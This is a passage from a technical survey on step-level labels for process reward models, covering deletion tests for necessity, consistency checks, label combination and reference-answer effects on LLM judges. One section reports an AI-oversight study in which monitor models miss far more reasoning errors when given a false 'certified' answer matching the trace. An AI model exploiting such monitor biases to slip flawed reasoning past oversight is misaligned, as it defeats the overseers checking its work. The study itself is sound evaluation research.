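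The new rules don't settle how to judge step 4 of the original marble trace, because they cover false claims that later steps use, and step 4 uses a true claim that was badly justified.

### Necessity: the deletion test

A solution needs a step if it would fall apart without it. Song and colleagues define redundancy in this way: a redundant step is one that can go without affecting the correctness of the solution path. To make the test exact, let $S$ be the set of steps in a trace, and let $D(S) = 1$ if those steps together establish the trace's conclusion. Step $t$ is necessary if

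$$D(S) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad D(S \setminus \{s_t\}) = 0.$$

The definition fails when the trace's conclusion depends on an invalid step. In the marble trace, $D(S)$ is already 0 because nothing valid connects 16/64 to 1/4, so no step counts as necessary. A more practical version ignores validity and counts a step as necessary if the trace uses it to reach the conclusion, directly or through other steps. Step 4 uses step 3, which uses step 1, but nothing uses step 2, so $n_t$ is 1, 0, 1 for the first three steps. Step 4 only repeats the result of step 3, so strictly it is unnecessary too. It is sensible to exempt the line that states the answer, since a program needs it to grade the trace.

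Traces with more than one route to the answer cause a different problem. Suppose a solution reaches 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16, and then again by subtracting 48/64 from 1. Deleting any step from one route leaves the other intact, so every step that belongs to only one route is unnecessary, although deleting them all would leave no argument. Judging the steps in order avoids this, because the division is needed when it appears and only the subtraction is surplus. But then the label depends on which route the model wrote first.

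Steps that check earlier work are also hard to label for necessity. "Four times 16 is 64, so the division is right" adds nothing to the derivation, so it fails the deletion test. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example where such a check may have mattered. The problem asks for the degree of a polynomial written as a sum of three quadratic fractions. The model first concluded that the polynomial was $x^2$ and had degree 2. It then tried some numbers, got the constant 1, identified the contradiction, and argued that a polynomial of degree at most 2 that equals 1 at three points must be constant. Its final answer, 0, is correct. The last argument holds without the trial with numbers, so the trial is logically unnecessary, but without it the model might well have stopped at 2.

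Step labels are poorly suited to checking the converse of necessity, which is whether every needed step is present. A missing step can't have a label, so the judge can only mark down the step after the gap. *DPRM* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing whole chains. It trains a model to prefer a true chain of reasoning to one corrupted by falsifying content, skipping steps or adding irrelevant ones. The model can then learn that a gap is bad without anyone having to assign the gap to a step.

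The reference answer $a^*$ helps a judge little in checking necessity, because the test is whether a step was needed for the trace's own conclusion, which the judge can already see. If that conclusion matches $a^*$, the judge learns that the steps were needed for a correct conclusion. If it doesn't match, the judge must decide whether to assess which steps the wrong answer needed or which steps a right answer would have needed, and the second would require knowing how a right solution goes.

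### PRMs and redundant steps

PRMs are poor at detecting redundant steps. On the redundant steps in the benchmark from Song and colleagues, the fourteen open PRMs averaged 50.5, about the same as guessing, while people scored 80.2. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.7 on contradicted facts but only 50.4 on redundant steps. The PRMs averaged 52.9 on circular reasoning, which the benchmark treats as a separate kind of redundancy.

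This may reflect their training labels more than their abilities. A redundant step is usually true, so a PRM trained on correctness labels is behaving as trained when it scores the step highly, but the benchmark counts that as a miss. General models instructed to look for such flaws did better: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 68.5 and o1-mini 65.6, though GPT-4o scored only 57.0. A teacher judge may therefore be able to teach a PRM something about redundancy, if its labels mark redundancy separately from correctness. Redundant steps inserted by GPT-4o may also be easier or harder to notice than those that models write unprompted.

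Best-of-N selection doesn't reveal the weakness. Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to choose among eight solutions to each problem, then compared each PRM's selection accuracy with its benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. The *Math-Shepherd* model had the lowest benchmark score of the seven, 47.0, but the second-best selection accuracy. Evidently a PRM can pick right answers without being good at finding unnecessary or faulty steps.

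### Measures of usefulness

Several teams have built some form of necessity check into their training. SCOPE-RL uses a judge that is given the reference answer and labels steps only in solutions that end correctly. The judge assigns each step one of five labels, four of which carry a penalty weight $\lambda$.

| Label | Meaning | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Goes back on a correct step without good reason | 0.25 |
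| Error | Contains a mistake | 0.40 |
| Redundant | True, but repeats something already established | 0.20 |
| Mechanical | Correct routine calculation | 0.05 |
| Useful | Advances the solution in a substantial way | none |

With $N$ steps, a share $S_u$ of useful ones and a share $r_k$ of each penalised kind, the reward is

$$Q = S_u \cdot \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\,\ln(N+1)}.$$

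The last factor mildly favours short solutions. A solution with a wrong final answer gets zero.

For the marble trace, a careful judge might choose useful, redundant, error and redundant. "Redundant" isn't a perfect fit for "64 is a power of two", which doesn't repeat anything, but no other label is closer. The reward is then $0.25 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.554 \approx 0.112$. If step 3 were a proper division by 16, which would count as mechanical, the reward would be about 0.123. Cancelling the sixes therefore lowers the reward by only 9%, because the reward depends mostly on the share of useful steps, and neither version of step 3 is useful. The training method, GRPO, rescales rewards within a group of solutions to the same problem, so a small difference can still have some effect if all of them end correctly.

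Training on this reward made solutions more concise. Liu and colleagues first trained a model with a different method, which rewarded correct answers to intermediate questions, and then switched to the judge's labels. In one of their two main experiments, the second stage raised the share of useful steps from 60.7% to 64.5% and cut the average length from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. Average accuracy barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.4%.

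To check the labels, two experts marked about 1,250 steps as useful or not useful. They agreed with each other on 90% of the steps, and a judge agreed with their shared verdicts almost as often, on 88%. This check covers only whether a step is useful. The judge's ability to tell an error from a harmless repetition matters more for a PRM and remains untested. The check also used a different judge (Gemini 3 Flash) from the one that produced the training rewards (GPT-4.1-mini).

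Searching for a step's result in the later text takes no understanding, unlike judging whether the step is useful. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used this kind of search in *GLoRe* to clean up Monte Carlo labels. These labels are unreliable when a continuation ignores the earlier steps and solves the problem afresh, because its outcome then gives no evidence about those steps. The researchers therefore required every intermediate result to appear again later, and checked this with a string search.

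The rule would catch an idle step if the step stated a result to look for. If step 2 of the marble trace had said that 64 is $2^6$, a continuation that never mentioned $2^6$ again wouldn't count in the step's favour. Step 3 would pass because its result, 1/4, appears in step 4. String matching misses a result when a later step writes 0.25 for 1/4, and it can match a common number by accident. Havrilla and colleagues found that this filter, together with balancing the numbers of positive and negative labels, improved the ranking of solutions on GSM8K, but they didn't report how much of the gain came from the filter alone.

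For agents, which act through tools instead of writing a proof, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, ask the judge to decide independently whether each step was critical and whether it was a misstep. In their customer-service tasks, a step is critical if it carries out an action that the grader checks for, or is a necessary precondition of one. Greetings and confirmations aren't critical, even if they help. The team trains only on critical steps. Without the question about criticality, the judge tended to call every step wrong.

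The verdicts are less independent than they look, because the judge may call something an error only if it affects the outcome. Importance is therefore part of the definition of an error. The judge is also given much more than a final answer: it sees the reference actions, the grading criteria and the user's hidden instructions. When Zeng and colleagues withheld all this, the average task completion rate of agents trained on the judge's critiques was about 7.5 percentage points lower. Because the withheld information included the correct actions, the result doesn't show how useful a final answer alone would be.

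Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define necessity through the outcome directly. Given that an agent succeeded, they ask how necessary each action was. Their measure is the probability of the action $a$ in situation $s$ when success is known, divided by its ordinary probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{P(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

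The right-hand side is the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. This is a ratio of values, as in a value model, so it is unrelated to the deletion test, and cancelling the sixes would score well on this ratio.

Tan and colleagues put the successful outcome into the model's prompt, compute the probability the model assigns to each action, and divide it by the average over the whole run. Within successful runs, they ignore scores that would count against an action. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on simulated household tasks from 77.6% with plain GRPO to 91.4%. Value in hindsight is therefore a useful signal for training an agent to succeed, but using it as a step label for a PRM would again confuse promising steps with valid ones.

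### Consistency with what?

The consistency check needs to specify what a step should be consistent with. This could be the earlier steps, the conclusion of the step's own trace, or the reference answer. If the prompt doesn't specify which, the judge has to choose.

A step is consistent if it agrees with the earlier steps. Song and colleagues define an inconsistency as a contradiction between two steps of the same solution. At least one of the two must be false, and the judge can establish this without knowing the answer or even the subject. On this kind of error, the open PRMs averaged 58.1 and people averaged 85.0.

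A contradiction between two steps doesn't show which one is wrong. In the repaired trace, step 4 contradicts step 2, but step 4 is correct. A judge that always blames the later step will mark down corrections, which is the opposite of what should happen under error cessation. The absence of a contradiction is also weak evidence that the steps are correct. Steps 2 and 3 of the repaired trace agree with each other, but both are false. In the original marble trace, no step contradicts any other, so step 3 passes the consistency check.

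The consistency check tests whether the reasoning agrees with the trace's own conclusion. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning found enough evidence to answer a question, but whose final response refused to answer for lack of evidence. The remedy was a reward from a second model that estimates whether the reasoning entails the final decision. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) similarly prompts a language model to assess coherence, relevance and whether the reasoning supports the answer.

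It is useful to know when a trace fails the consistency check, but passing isn't evidence that the reasoning is sound, because bad reasoning can still fully support its conclusion. The marble trace's reasoning is bad, but it passes because steps 3 and 4 both end in 1/4.

Checking whether a step agrees with the reference answer $a^*$ repeats the outcome check. Most steps neither agree nor conflict with $a^*$. For example, "64 is a power of two" is not evidence for or against an answer of 1/4. The steps that do bear on $a^*$ are mostly near the end, where they state a value for the final result. Marking those steps for agreement amounts to comparing the final answer with $a^*$ again and recording the result as a step label. A judge that relies on this kind of agreement would add no information about the steps.

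*ChainUQ* (2026) uses one judge to compare the trace's conclusion with the reference and another to mark the steps. The second judge receives the question, the supporting passages, the steps and the trace's conclusion, but not the reference, so that the step labels don't simply encode the right answer. This separation works best on traces with wrong answers, where the reference would reveal that something had gone wrong. When the answer is right, the second judge still receives $a^*$ in the trace's conclusion, but with no indication that it is right.

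### From three marks to one label

An ordinary PRM learns from one number per step, so a developer with three marks per step has to combine them. The first three columns below show the marks for the marble trace if $k_t$ means agreement with earlier steps, each step is judged alone, and step 4 is exempt from the deletion test. The next two columns show the marks combined by conjunction and by a weighted sum, and the last repeats the SCOPE-RL labels given earlier.

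| Step | $c_t$ | $n_t$ | $k_t$ | All three | $0.6c_t + 0.2n_t + 0.2k_t$ | One class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The chance is 16/64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Useful |
| 2. 64 is a power of two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Redundant |
| 3. Cancel the sixes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Error |
| 4. The answer is 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Redundant |

The conjunction passes a step only if the step passes every check. It gives step 2, a harmless remark, and step 3, an invalid calculation, the same label of 0, so the student learns to treat them alike. The problem is worse when traces are cut after their first error, which is common practice. The cut then comes after step 2, and step 3, the only real error in the trace, never reaches the training set.

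A weighted sum keeps the two steps apart, as long as the weights suit the threshold. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and a step passes if its sum is at least $\theta$. A step that fails only on correctness scores $1 - w_c$, and one that fails only on necessity scores $1 - w_n$. To reject the first and accept the second, the developer needs

$$w_c > 1 - \theta \ge w_n.$$

With $\theta = 0.5$, correctness must have more than half of the total weight. With three equal weights, step 3 would score 0.67 and pass despite being wrong, because it is necessary and consistent with its neighbours. *LegalReasoner* (2025) uses a similar threshold for court cases. It assesses each step for correctness, progress towards the judgment and potential, and counts a step as erroneous if its final score is too low. If poor progress alone can bring a score below the threshold, some of the steps flagged as errors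 will be correct.

The developer could skip the threshold and train on the sum itself. The student would then minimize the cross-entropy loss by predicting 0.4 for step 3. But a PRM's output is supposed to be the probability that a step is correct, and 0.4 would also be the right prediction for a step the judge was unsure about. The student's score therefore wouldn't distinguish a doubtful step from one that is certainly wrong but well connected.

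A bad definition of consistency also distorts scores under the sum. Suppose $k_t$ means agreement with the reference answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which matches, so the step scores 0.4 as before. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the reference answer is 1/2, so the same move scores 0.2. The difference of 0.2 is the weight on consistency, and it depends only on whether the wrong method happened to give the right answer. Under the conjunction both steps get 0, provided that the judge marked correctness properly.

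Using several classes preserves more of the judge's verdict, but each step can have only one class, so the developer must rank them for steps that fit more than one. In the version of the SCOPE-RL prompt for evaluating models, reversion comes first, then error, redundant, mechanical and useful. Suppose a model has correctly found 1/4, doubts itself and changes the answer to 1/3. That step is both a reversion and an error, so it is labeled a reversion. Liu and colleagues locate the first error in a solution by looking for the label "error", so they would miss this step. A PRM trained on the same labels would also miss such mistakes unless reversions were treated as wrong steps too.

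Storing $c_t$, $n_t$ and $k_t$ separately avoids these problems. The student can have three outputs, each with its own cross-entropy loss, and whoever uses the student can decide later how much a redundant step should matter. Someone looking for errors would use only the correctness output, while someone trying to shorten solutions would also use the necessity output. However, each kind of mark needs its own check against human labels. If that is too much work, the simplest safe choice is to train on $c_t$ and use the other two marks only to filter the data.

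## How knowing the answer changes the judge's verdicts

A reference answer gives a judge little direct evidence about whether any single step is correct, but it may still change the judge's verdicts. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much by having eight language models check the same physics solutions with and without the reference answer, and later with a false one. They were studying AI oversight, where one model monitors another's written reasoning, but the monitor, like a teacher judge, has to find the first wrong step.

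### Physics solutions with natural errors

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that current models often fail. Yeadon and colleagues kept the physics questions without images, then removed those that were multiple-choice, needed only recall or were ill-posed, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every question once, producing 237 traces. Nobody inserted errors, so the mistakes are ones that strong models make.

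Each trace has two independent labels, one for the final answer and one for the first false step. A step is false if it makes a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the trace's own earlier reasoning. Skipping a derivation is not an error, and neither is trying an approach and dropping it. But a false claim counts even if the trace later repairs it or never uses it. In the repaired marble trace, the first error would be step 2, which gives 64 divided by 16 as 3.

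Physicists labelled 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels and produced its own, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements between the physicists and the models without seeing which side had proposed which label. On the traces that both sides labelled, they agreed about the final answer 95.6% of the time and about whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The highest achievable score for finding the exact step is therefore well below 100%.

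The final labels divide the traces into 130 with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 that contain an error but still reach the right answer.

### From no answer to a certified answer

The judges ranged from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, to Anthropic's Fable 5. Yeadon and colleagues varied what the prompt revealed:

- In the blind condition, the judge saw only the problem and the trace.
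- In the hint condition, it also saw the reference answer, but the prompt described this as an unverified proposal.
- In the certified condition, the prompt described the answer as known to be correct, and warned that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.
- In the revision condition, the judge first gave a blind verdict, then saw the certified answer and could change its mind.

The main score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of erroneous traces that the judge flags and the share of clean traces that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Exact localization is the share of the 107 erroneous traces in which the judge correctly identifies the first error. The table gives averages over the eight judges.

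| | Blind | Hint | Certified | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| Exact localization | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.418 |

Seeing the certified answer improved both halves of judges' balanced accuracy. On average, the share of erroneous traces they flagged rose from 61.9% to 83.6%, and the share of clean traces they passed rose from 65.5% to 75.7%. Individual judges differed widely. Without the answer, Fable 5 scored 0.844, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.525 because it flagged almost everything, including 92% of the clean traces.

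These gains look less impressive beside the answer-only rule from the *ProcessBench* example, which flags exactly the traces with a wrong final answer. Here it flags 83 of the 107 erroneous traces and none of the clean ones, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{83}{107} + 1\right) = 0.888.$$

This is higher than the judges' average with the certified answer, even though the rule ignores the steps. A judge could therefore gain a lot of balanced accuracy from the reference answer without getting better at checking steps.

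### Which errors the judges found

To see where the gain came from, Yeadon and colleagues split the erroneous traces by whether the final answer was correct. On traces with a wrong final answer, the certified answer raised recall, the share of erroneous traces that the judge flags, by 0.299, from about 65% to 95%. On erroneous traces with a correct final answer, recall fell by 0.083, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for that change runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the data don't establish that the certified answer lowered recall, but they make a gain of more than a few points unlikely. For all eight judges, the certified answer helped more on the wrong-answer traces.

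Knowing the certified answer helped weak judges a great deal on wrong-answer traces. Qwen3-32B was close to guessing in the blind condition, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528, but with the certified answer it flagged 96.2% of these traces, almost as many as Fable 5 (98.8%). The answer alone is unlikely to have taught it enough physics to explain this improvement. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than checking an answer, because the judge must verify many intermediate steps. The certified answer shows the judge whether the final answer is right, but the judge must still verify the steps itself.

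Among the 154 traces with a right answer, seeing the certified answer barely improved the judges' ability to tell flawed traces from clean ones, with balanced accuracy rising from 0.586 to 0.597. The judges became more willing to pass any trace whose answer matched, which is correct for the clean traces but a mistake for the 24 flawed ones.

Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on a trustworthy answer isn't irrational, and their own counts show why. Before a judge knows anything about the answer, the odds that a trace contains an error are 107 to 130. If the answer is right, the odds drop to 24 to 130. Let $L$ measure the evidence in the steps, as the number of times likelier that evidence would be in a flawed trace than in a clean one. A judge that flags a trace when an error is more likely than not needs

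$$L \cdot \frac{107}{130} > 1, \ \text{ so } L > 1.2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L \cdot \frac{24}{130} > 1, \ \text{ so } L > 5.4,$$

without and with the knowledge that the answer is right. A mild doubt about step 6 may justify a flag in the first case but not in the second. The judges didn't know these counts, but any judge that expects right answers to come mostly from sound reasoning should move in the same direction. A plain falsehood such as "64 divided by 16 is 3" is different. The evidence for an error is then overwhelming, and no final answer should change the verdict.

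Treating the judge's verdict as evidence about the steps alone causes problems, and a developer does this when storing the verdict as a training label.

The revision condition shows the same shift within single traces. After seeing the certified answer, the judges flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the correct-answer error traces they had passed. Judges also withdraw some flags whenever they reconsider, so Yeadon and colleagues subtracted the withdrawal rate measured in a control where the judge reconsidered without seeing the answer. Seeing the answer led judges to withdraw an extra 41% of their mistaken flags on clean traces and an extra 19% of their correct flags on correct-answer error traces.

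### Finding the right step

The certified answer helped the judge more in detecting that a trace had an error than in locating the first error. The table shows the results for the 107 erroneous traces.

| Judge's verdict | Blind | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Flag before the first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Flag on the first error | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Flag after the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| No flag | 38.3% | 16.5% |

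When the judge knew the final answer, the share of erroneous traces it missed fell by about 22 percentage points, while the share it flagged at the correct step rose by 12 and the share it flagged at a later step rose by 14. When it flagged an erroneous trace, it named the correct step about 45% of the time, up only slightly from 42% without the answer.

That comparison is a little harsh, because the newly flagged traces are ones the judge couldn't fault before, and their errors are probably harder to find. Yeadon and colleagues also compared the judges with a random baseline that flags the same traces but picks the step by chance. If $L_0$ is the exact localization rate and $L_{\text{chance}}$ the baseline's rate, then

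$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{chance}}}{1 - L_{\text{chance}}}$$

is 0 for random placement and 1 for perfect placement. It rose from 0.199 to 0.306, so some of the improvement is real. On 19 traces where the physicists, the language models and the final label all agreed on the step, exact localization rose from 38.2% to 63.2%. Ambiguous labels therefore lower the scores but don't explain the gain.

The judge may flag errors late because it works backwards from the conclusion, although the experiment can't confirm this. If a marble trace ends in 1/3, the conflict with 1/4 is easiest to see in the last line, but the faulty division is further up. If the judge flags the last line, a developer who cuts traces after the first flagged error would keep that division as a correct step.

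Judges located the most first errors, 41.8%, when they had to commit to a verdict before seeing the answer. This may be because they had to assess the steps without the answer first, though they also flagged more traces overall. Hiding the later steps didn't help. Judges that saw one more step at a time and never saw the reference answer located only 19.6% of first errors, fewer than in the ordinary blind condition, and had a balanced accuracy of 0.614. In this format, a judge makes a separate decision at every step, and one false alarm is enough to flag the whole trace, so long traces are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

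### The 24 correct-answer error traces

Few of these traces resemble the marble example. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by the part that the error played in the solution.

| Role of the error | Traces | Recall, blind | Recall, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned branch, or repaired later | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| In a side claim | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| Numerical or algebraic, with no effect on the answer | 7 | 57% | 55% |
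| In the argument for the answer | 2 | 88% | 56% |

In one trace of the third kind, a model mistakenly included an extra factor in two parts of a calculation. The factor was either 1 or −1, so its square was 1 and the mistake did not affect the result.

Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. One question asked how putting a mute on the bridge changes a violin's response, including whether a particular resonance frequency goes up or down. The model argued that the amplitude decreases and answered "down". The frequency does go down, but the cause is the mute's added mass. The other question asked how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that the nonzero ones come in identical pairs. Two of them are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the model's count was still correct.

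With so few traces, we can conclude very little from the fall in the last row of the table. The result for all 24 traces is more informative about harmless errors than about arguments that fail, but a PRM still needs labels for harmless errors.

The labels are also least certain here. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24, and the people and models who labelled the traces had the reference answer. If knowing the answer makes errors harder to notice in right-answer traces, the labellers may also have missed some and labelled a few flawed traces "clean".

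### Fallacy oversight

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve biases in language-model judges, including fallacy oversight, the habit of overlooking bad reasoning when the result is right. In the test for this bias, a judge compares two responses to the same question, both with the right final answer. A language model then rewrites the reasoning of one response to make no sense but keeps its conclusion. On a scale where 1 means the bias has no effect, six judges from 2024 or earlier scored between 0.917 and 0.985.

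Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test on newer judges with 500 pairs of responses to school mathematics, competition mathematics and science questions. The rewriting ruins the better response, so the judge should switch to the other one. Judges also change their verdicts at random, which the researchers measured by sending the original prompt twice. If $RR$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the rewriting and $CR$ the share that stay the same on a plain repeat, then

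$$E = RR - (1 - CR)$$

estimates the share of flaws that the judge overlooks, beyond what chance explains. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked 35 in 100 and GPT-4o only 1. Five judges from 2026 overlooked between 2 and 10, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at the low end and Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high end.

These judges clearly read the reasoning, but the flaws were very easy to see. One rewritten answer to a question about the price of a pen includes consulting the riddle of the Sphinx and subtracting the square root of a dragon's scale. The judge could also compare it with a sound response. A teacher judge usually reads one trace by itself, and the error may be a missing minus sign in a page of otherwise correct physics. Recent models' low rates of fallacy oversight are therefore compatible with missing about half of the errors in the 24 physics traces. The test didn't give judges a reference answer,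 so it can't show whether a judge would drop an objection after learning that the conclusion is right.

### Changing only the certified answer

Wrong-answer traces and correct-answer traces with errors differ in outcome, but their errors may also differ in size, position and difficulty. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept each trace the same and changed only the certified answer. They excluded Kimi K3 because its provider locks a setting that makes its output more random, which left seven judges.

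In the first test, the judges saw 82 wrong-answer traces, each with its own wrong answer presented as the certified one. A marble trace that ended in 1/3, for example, would come with a note that 1/3 is known to be correct. The share of traces flagged was 0.659 lower than when the judges saw the true answer (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711). It was also 0.389 lower than in the blind condition, so the judges were worse at flagging these traces when given a false answer that matched the conclusion than when given no answer.

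Part of this drop could come from judges that never found the error and flagged the trace only because its answer looked doubtful. To check, Yeadon and colleagues looked at 177 cases in which a judge had named the exact first error when blind. The judge passed the trace in 2 of those cases when given the true answer, and in 98 (55%) when given a false answer that matched the trace's conclusion.

Even the stronger judges flagged far fewer traces with the false answer than when blind. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%, and Fable 5's fell from 83% to 19%. Every judge, including the weakest, flagged more traces when it was blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least between the true answer and the false one, because it flagged nearly everything in both cases.

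The reverse experiment used 50 clean traces and presented as certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580 (interval 0.451 to 0.699). Only the conclusion conflicted with the prompt, so the judges could have limited their objections to it. But 165 of the 199 new flags (82.9%) blamed an earlier step, which was in fact correct if the traces really are clean. A prompt that contradicts the trace's answer gives the judge reason to infer that some step is wrong too, and the judge then names one.

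Experiments with false certificates show that a judge's verdict on the steps depends on whether the conclusion matches the supplied answer, but they don't measure how well judges work when the answer is reliable. The size of the effect may also be specific to very hard physics, where a judge has few ways to contradict the prompt.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite on easier material. Thirteen judges graded responses to short factual questions, first against the original reference answer and then against a false one. Many judges rejected responses that matched the false reference, even though they were instructed to grade against it. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference was the answer the judge would have given,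 so the likely cause was the conflict between the reference and the judge's own knowledge.

A judge may therefore resist a false answer when it is sure of the true one and defer to it when the question is hard. That would reassure developers, because easy questions are common in training data. GPT-5 was an exception. It lost at most 2.8 points under any of the main swaps that Lee and colleagues tried, so it nearly always graded by the false reference, as instructed. Following the reference this closely is useful when the reference is correct, but it makes errors in the reference more harmful.

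### The judge test in Cliff

A whole reference solution might help a judge more than a final answer can. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CLIFF* while developing a reinforcement learning method in which a teacher model finds the first mistake in each failed solution. They selected 50 mathematics traces with right answers and 50 with wrong ones, and experts marked the first mistake that led to each wrong answer. Three teachers then judged all 100 traces with one of three reference solutions: the teacher's own attempt, a verified solution or an incorrect one. Han and colleagues identify the strongest teacher only as "SOTA" (state of the art).

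| Teacher | Reference solution | Agreement with answer checker | Right-answer traces rejected, of 50 | Average distance from expert's step | Within one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Own | 88% | 11 | 3.00 | 68% |
| | Verified | 91% | 9 | 3.30 | 57% |
| | Incorrect | 60% | 36 | 4.70 | 42% |
| Gemma3-27B | Own | 86% | 14 | 4.52 | 39% |
| | Verified | 93% | 7 | 3.77 | 52% |
| | Incorrect | 51% | 44 | 5.56 | 44% |
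| SOTA | Own | 91% | 9 | 1.23 | 82% |
| | Verified | 92% | 8 | 1.21 | 80% |
| | Incorrect | 81% | 15 | 2.05 | 73% |

Han and colleagues list the rejected traces as "false negatives" but describe the term inconsistently. However, they explain some of these cases as right answers that rest on guesses or flawed reasoning, which makes sense only if the judge rejected a solution that the answer checker had accepted.

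With a verified solution instead of their own, all three teachers got better at predicting the outcome, as measured by agreement with the answer checker. The table shows no consistent improvement in localization, although Han and colleagues write that it improved as well. Gemma3-27B got closer to the step the experts chose, while the strongest teacher hardly changed. Qwen3-32B got further away on both measures, and its share of near-exact answers fell by 11 points. Each figure is based on at most 50 wrong-answer traces, so the changes for the two weaker teachers could be partly chance.

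Incorrect reference solutions did far more damage. Gemma3-27B rejected 44 of the 50 right-answer traces and Qwen3-32B rejected 36. This matches the reverse swap on the physics traces, where a false answer led judges to reject clean solutions. The strongest teacher rejected 15, so greater ability gave some protection here, unlike in the physics experiment. Perhaps it could solve these easier problems itself, since its own solutions were right 93% of the time.

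The test counts every trace with the right final answer as correct, so a judge loses a point when it catches a real error in one. Han and colleagues give an example. The problem asks how many three-digit numbers have an odd number of even digits, and the answer is 450. The solution allows five even digits in the hundreds place, although a three-digit number can't start with 0. It then wrongly excludes 0 in two other cases, and the errors cancel to give 450. A check within the solution gives 400, but the solution still answers 450.

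Qwen3-32B rejected this trace and identified the sentence with the error, even though its prompt describes a solution with a matching answer as "almost always correct" and allows only an undeniable error to count against it. The judge quoted that rule and decided that five choices for the hundreds digit was an undeniable error, which is the right way to treat overwhelming evidence in the steps. The prompt also instructs the judge to pass any step it is unsure of, so it would probably have accepted a subtler error.

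Another example shows how a reference solution can mislead a judge about where an error is. The problem places 268 numbers around a circle so that any 20 neighbours add up to 75. The solution being judged states correctly that the numbers repeat every 20 places, but solving the problem requires noticing that they also repeat every 4. The judge marked the statement about 20 places as the mistake, apparently because it was weaker than the fact needed. The expert chose sentence 25, where the solution draws an unfounded conclusion. Sentence 22 contains an earlier slip, giving 75 − (3 + 4 + 9) as 69 instead of 59. Nothing later depends on it, so the expert could pass over it, but it would be the first error under the rule that Yeadon and colleagues used. The trace therefore has three candidates for its first error, and part of the disagreement between judge and expert comes from how that term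 is defined.

### Faulty reference answers

Answer keys can also be wrong when no experimenter has altered them. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged the reference answer to be incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them. Fourteen of the 79 questions in the main experiment had such answers, and the judges saw corrected versions. The researchers dropped questions that had more than one defensible answer. One of these involved a formula for metal fatigue that needs a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed $10^7$, but $10^6$ is an equally standard choice, and a model that picks it gets a different result by sound reasoning.

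*HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic check of Humanity's Last Exam, sorts such defects by where they occur. An answer may be wrong, incomplete, too vague to verify or garbled by its notation. The question may lack the information needed to determine a solution, or later theory may have invalidated it. The worked solution can also have defects, including subtle errors in reasoning that looks right, so giving the judge a full reference solution instead of a final answer doesn't remove the problem.

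A rate of 16 in 99 is weak evidence about simpler datasets, because questions at the edge of expert knowledge are unusually hard to write and check. But a judge also needs the most help on hard questions. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the judge sees a wrong conclusion that the key confirms, as in the first swap. If the model solves the problem correctly, the judge sees sound reasoning that conflicts with the key, as in the second swap, and is likely to mark one of the steps wrong.

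Filtering by outcome does not protect against this. In training, Han and colleagues use the teacher's own solution as the reference only if its final answer passes the automatic checker. This removes many bad solutions when the answer key is right, but when the key is wrong, the checker rejects the teacher's correct solutions and passes only those that reach the same wrong answer.

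## Label errors that depend on the outcome

A false-positive label marks a wrong step as correct, as when a judge misses an error, and a false-negative label marks a correct step as wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms for Monte Carlo labels, which are wrong when a solver later repairs a wrong step or fails after a correct one.

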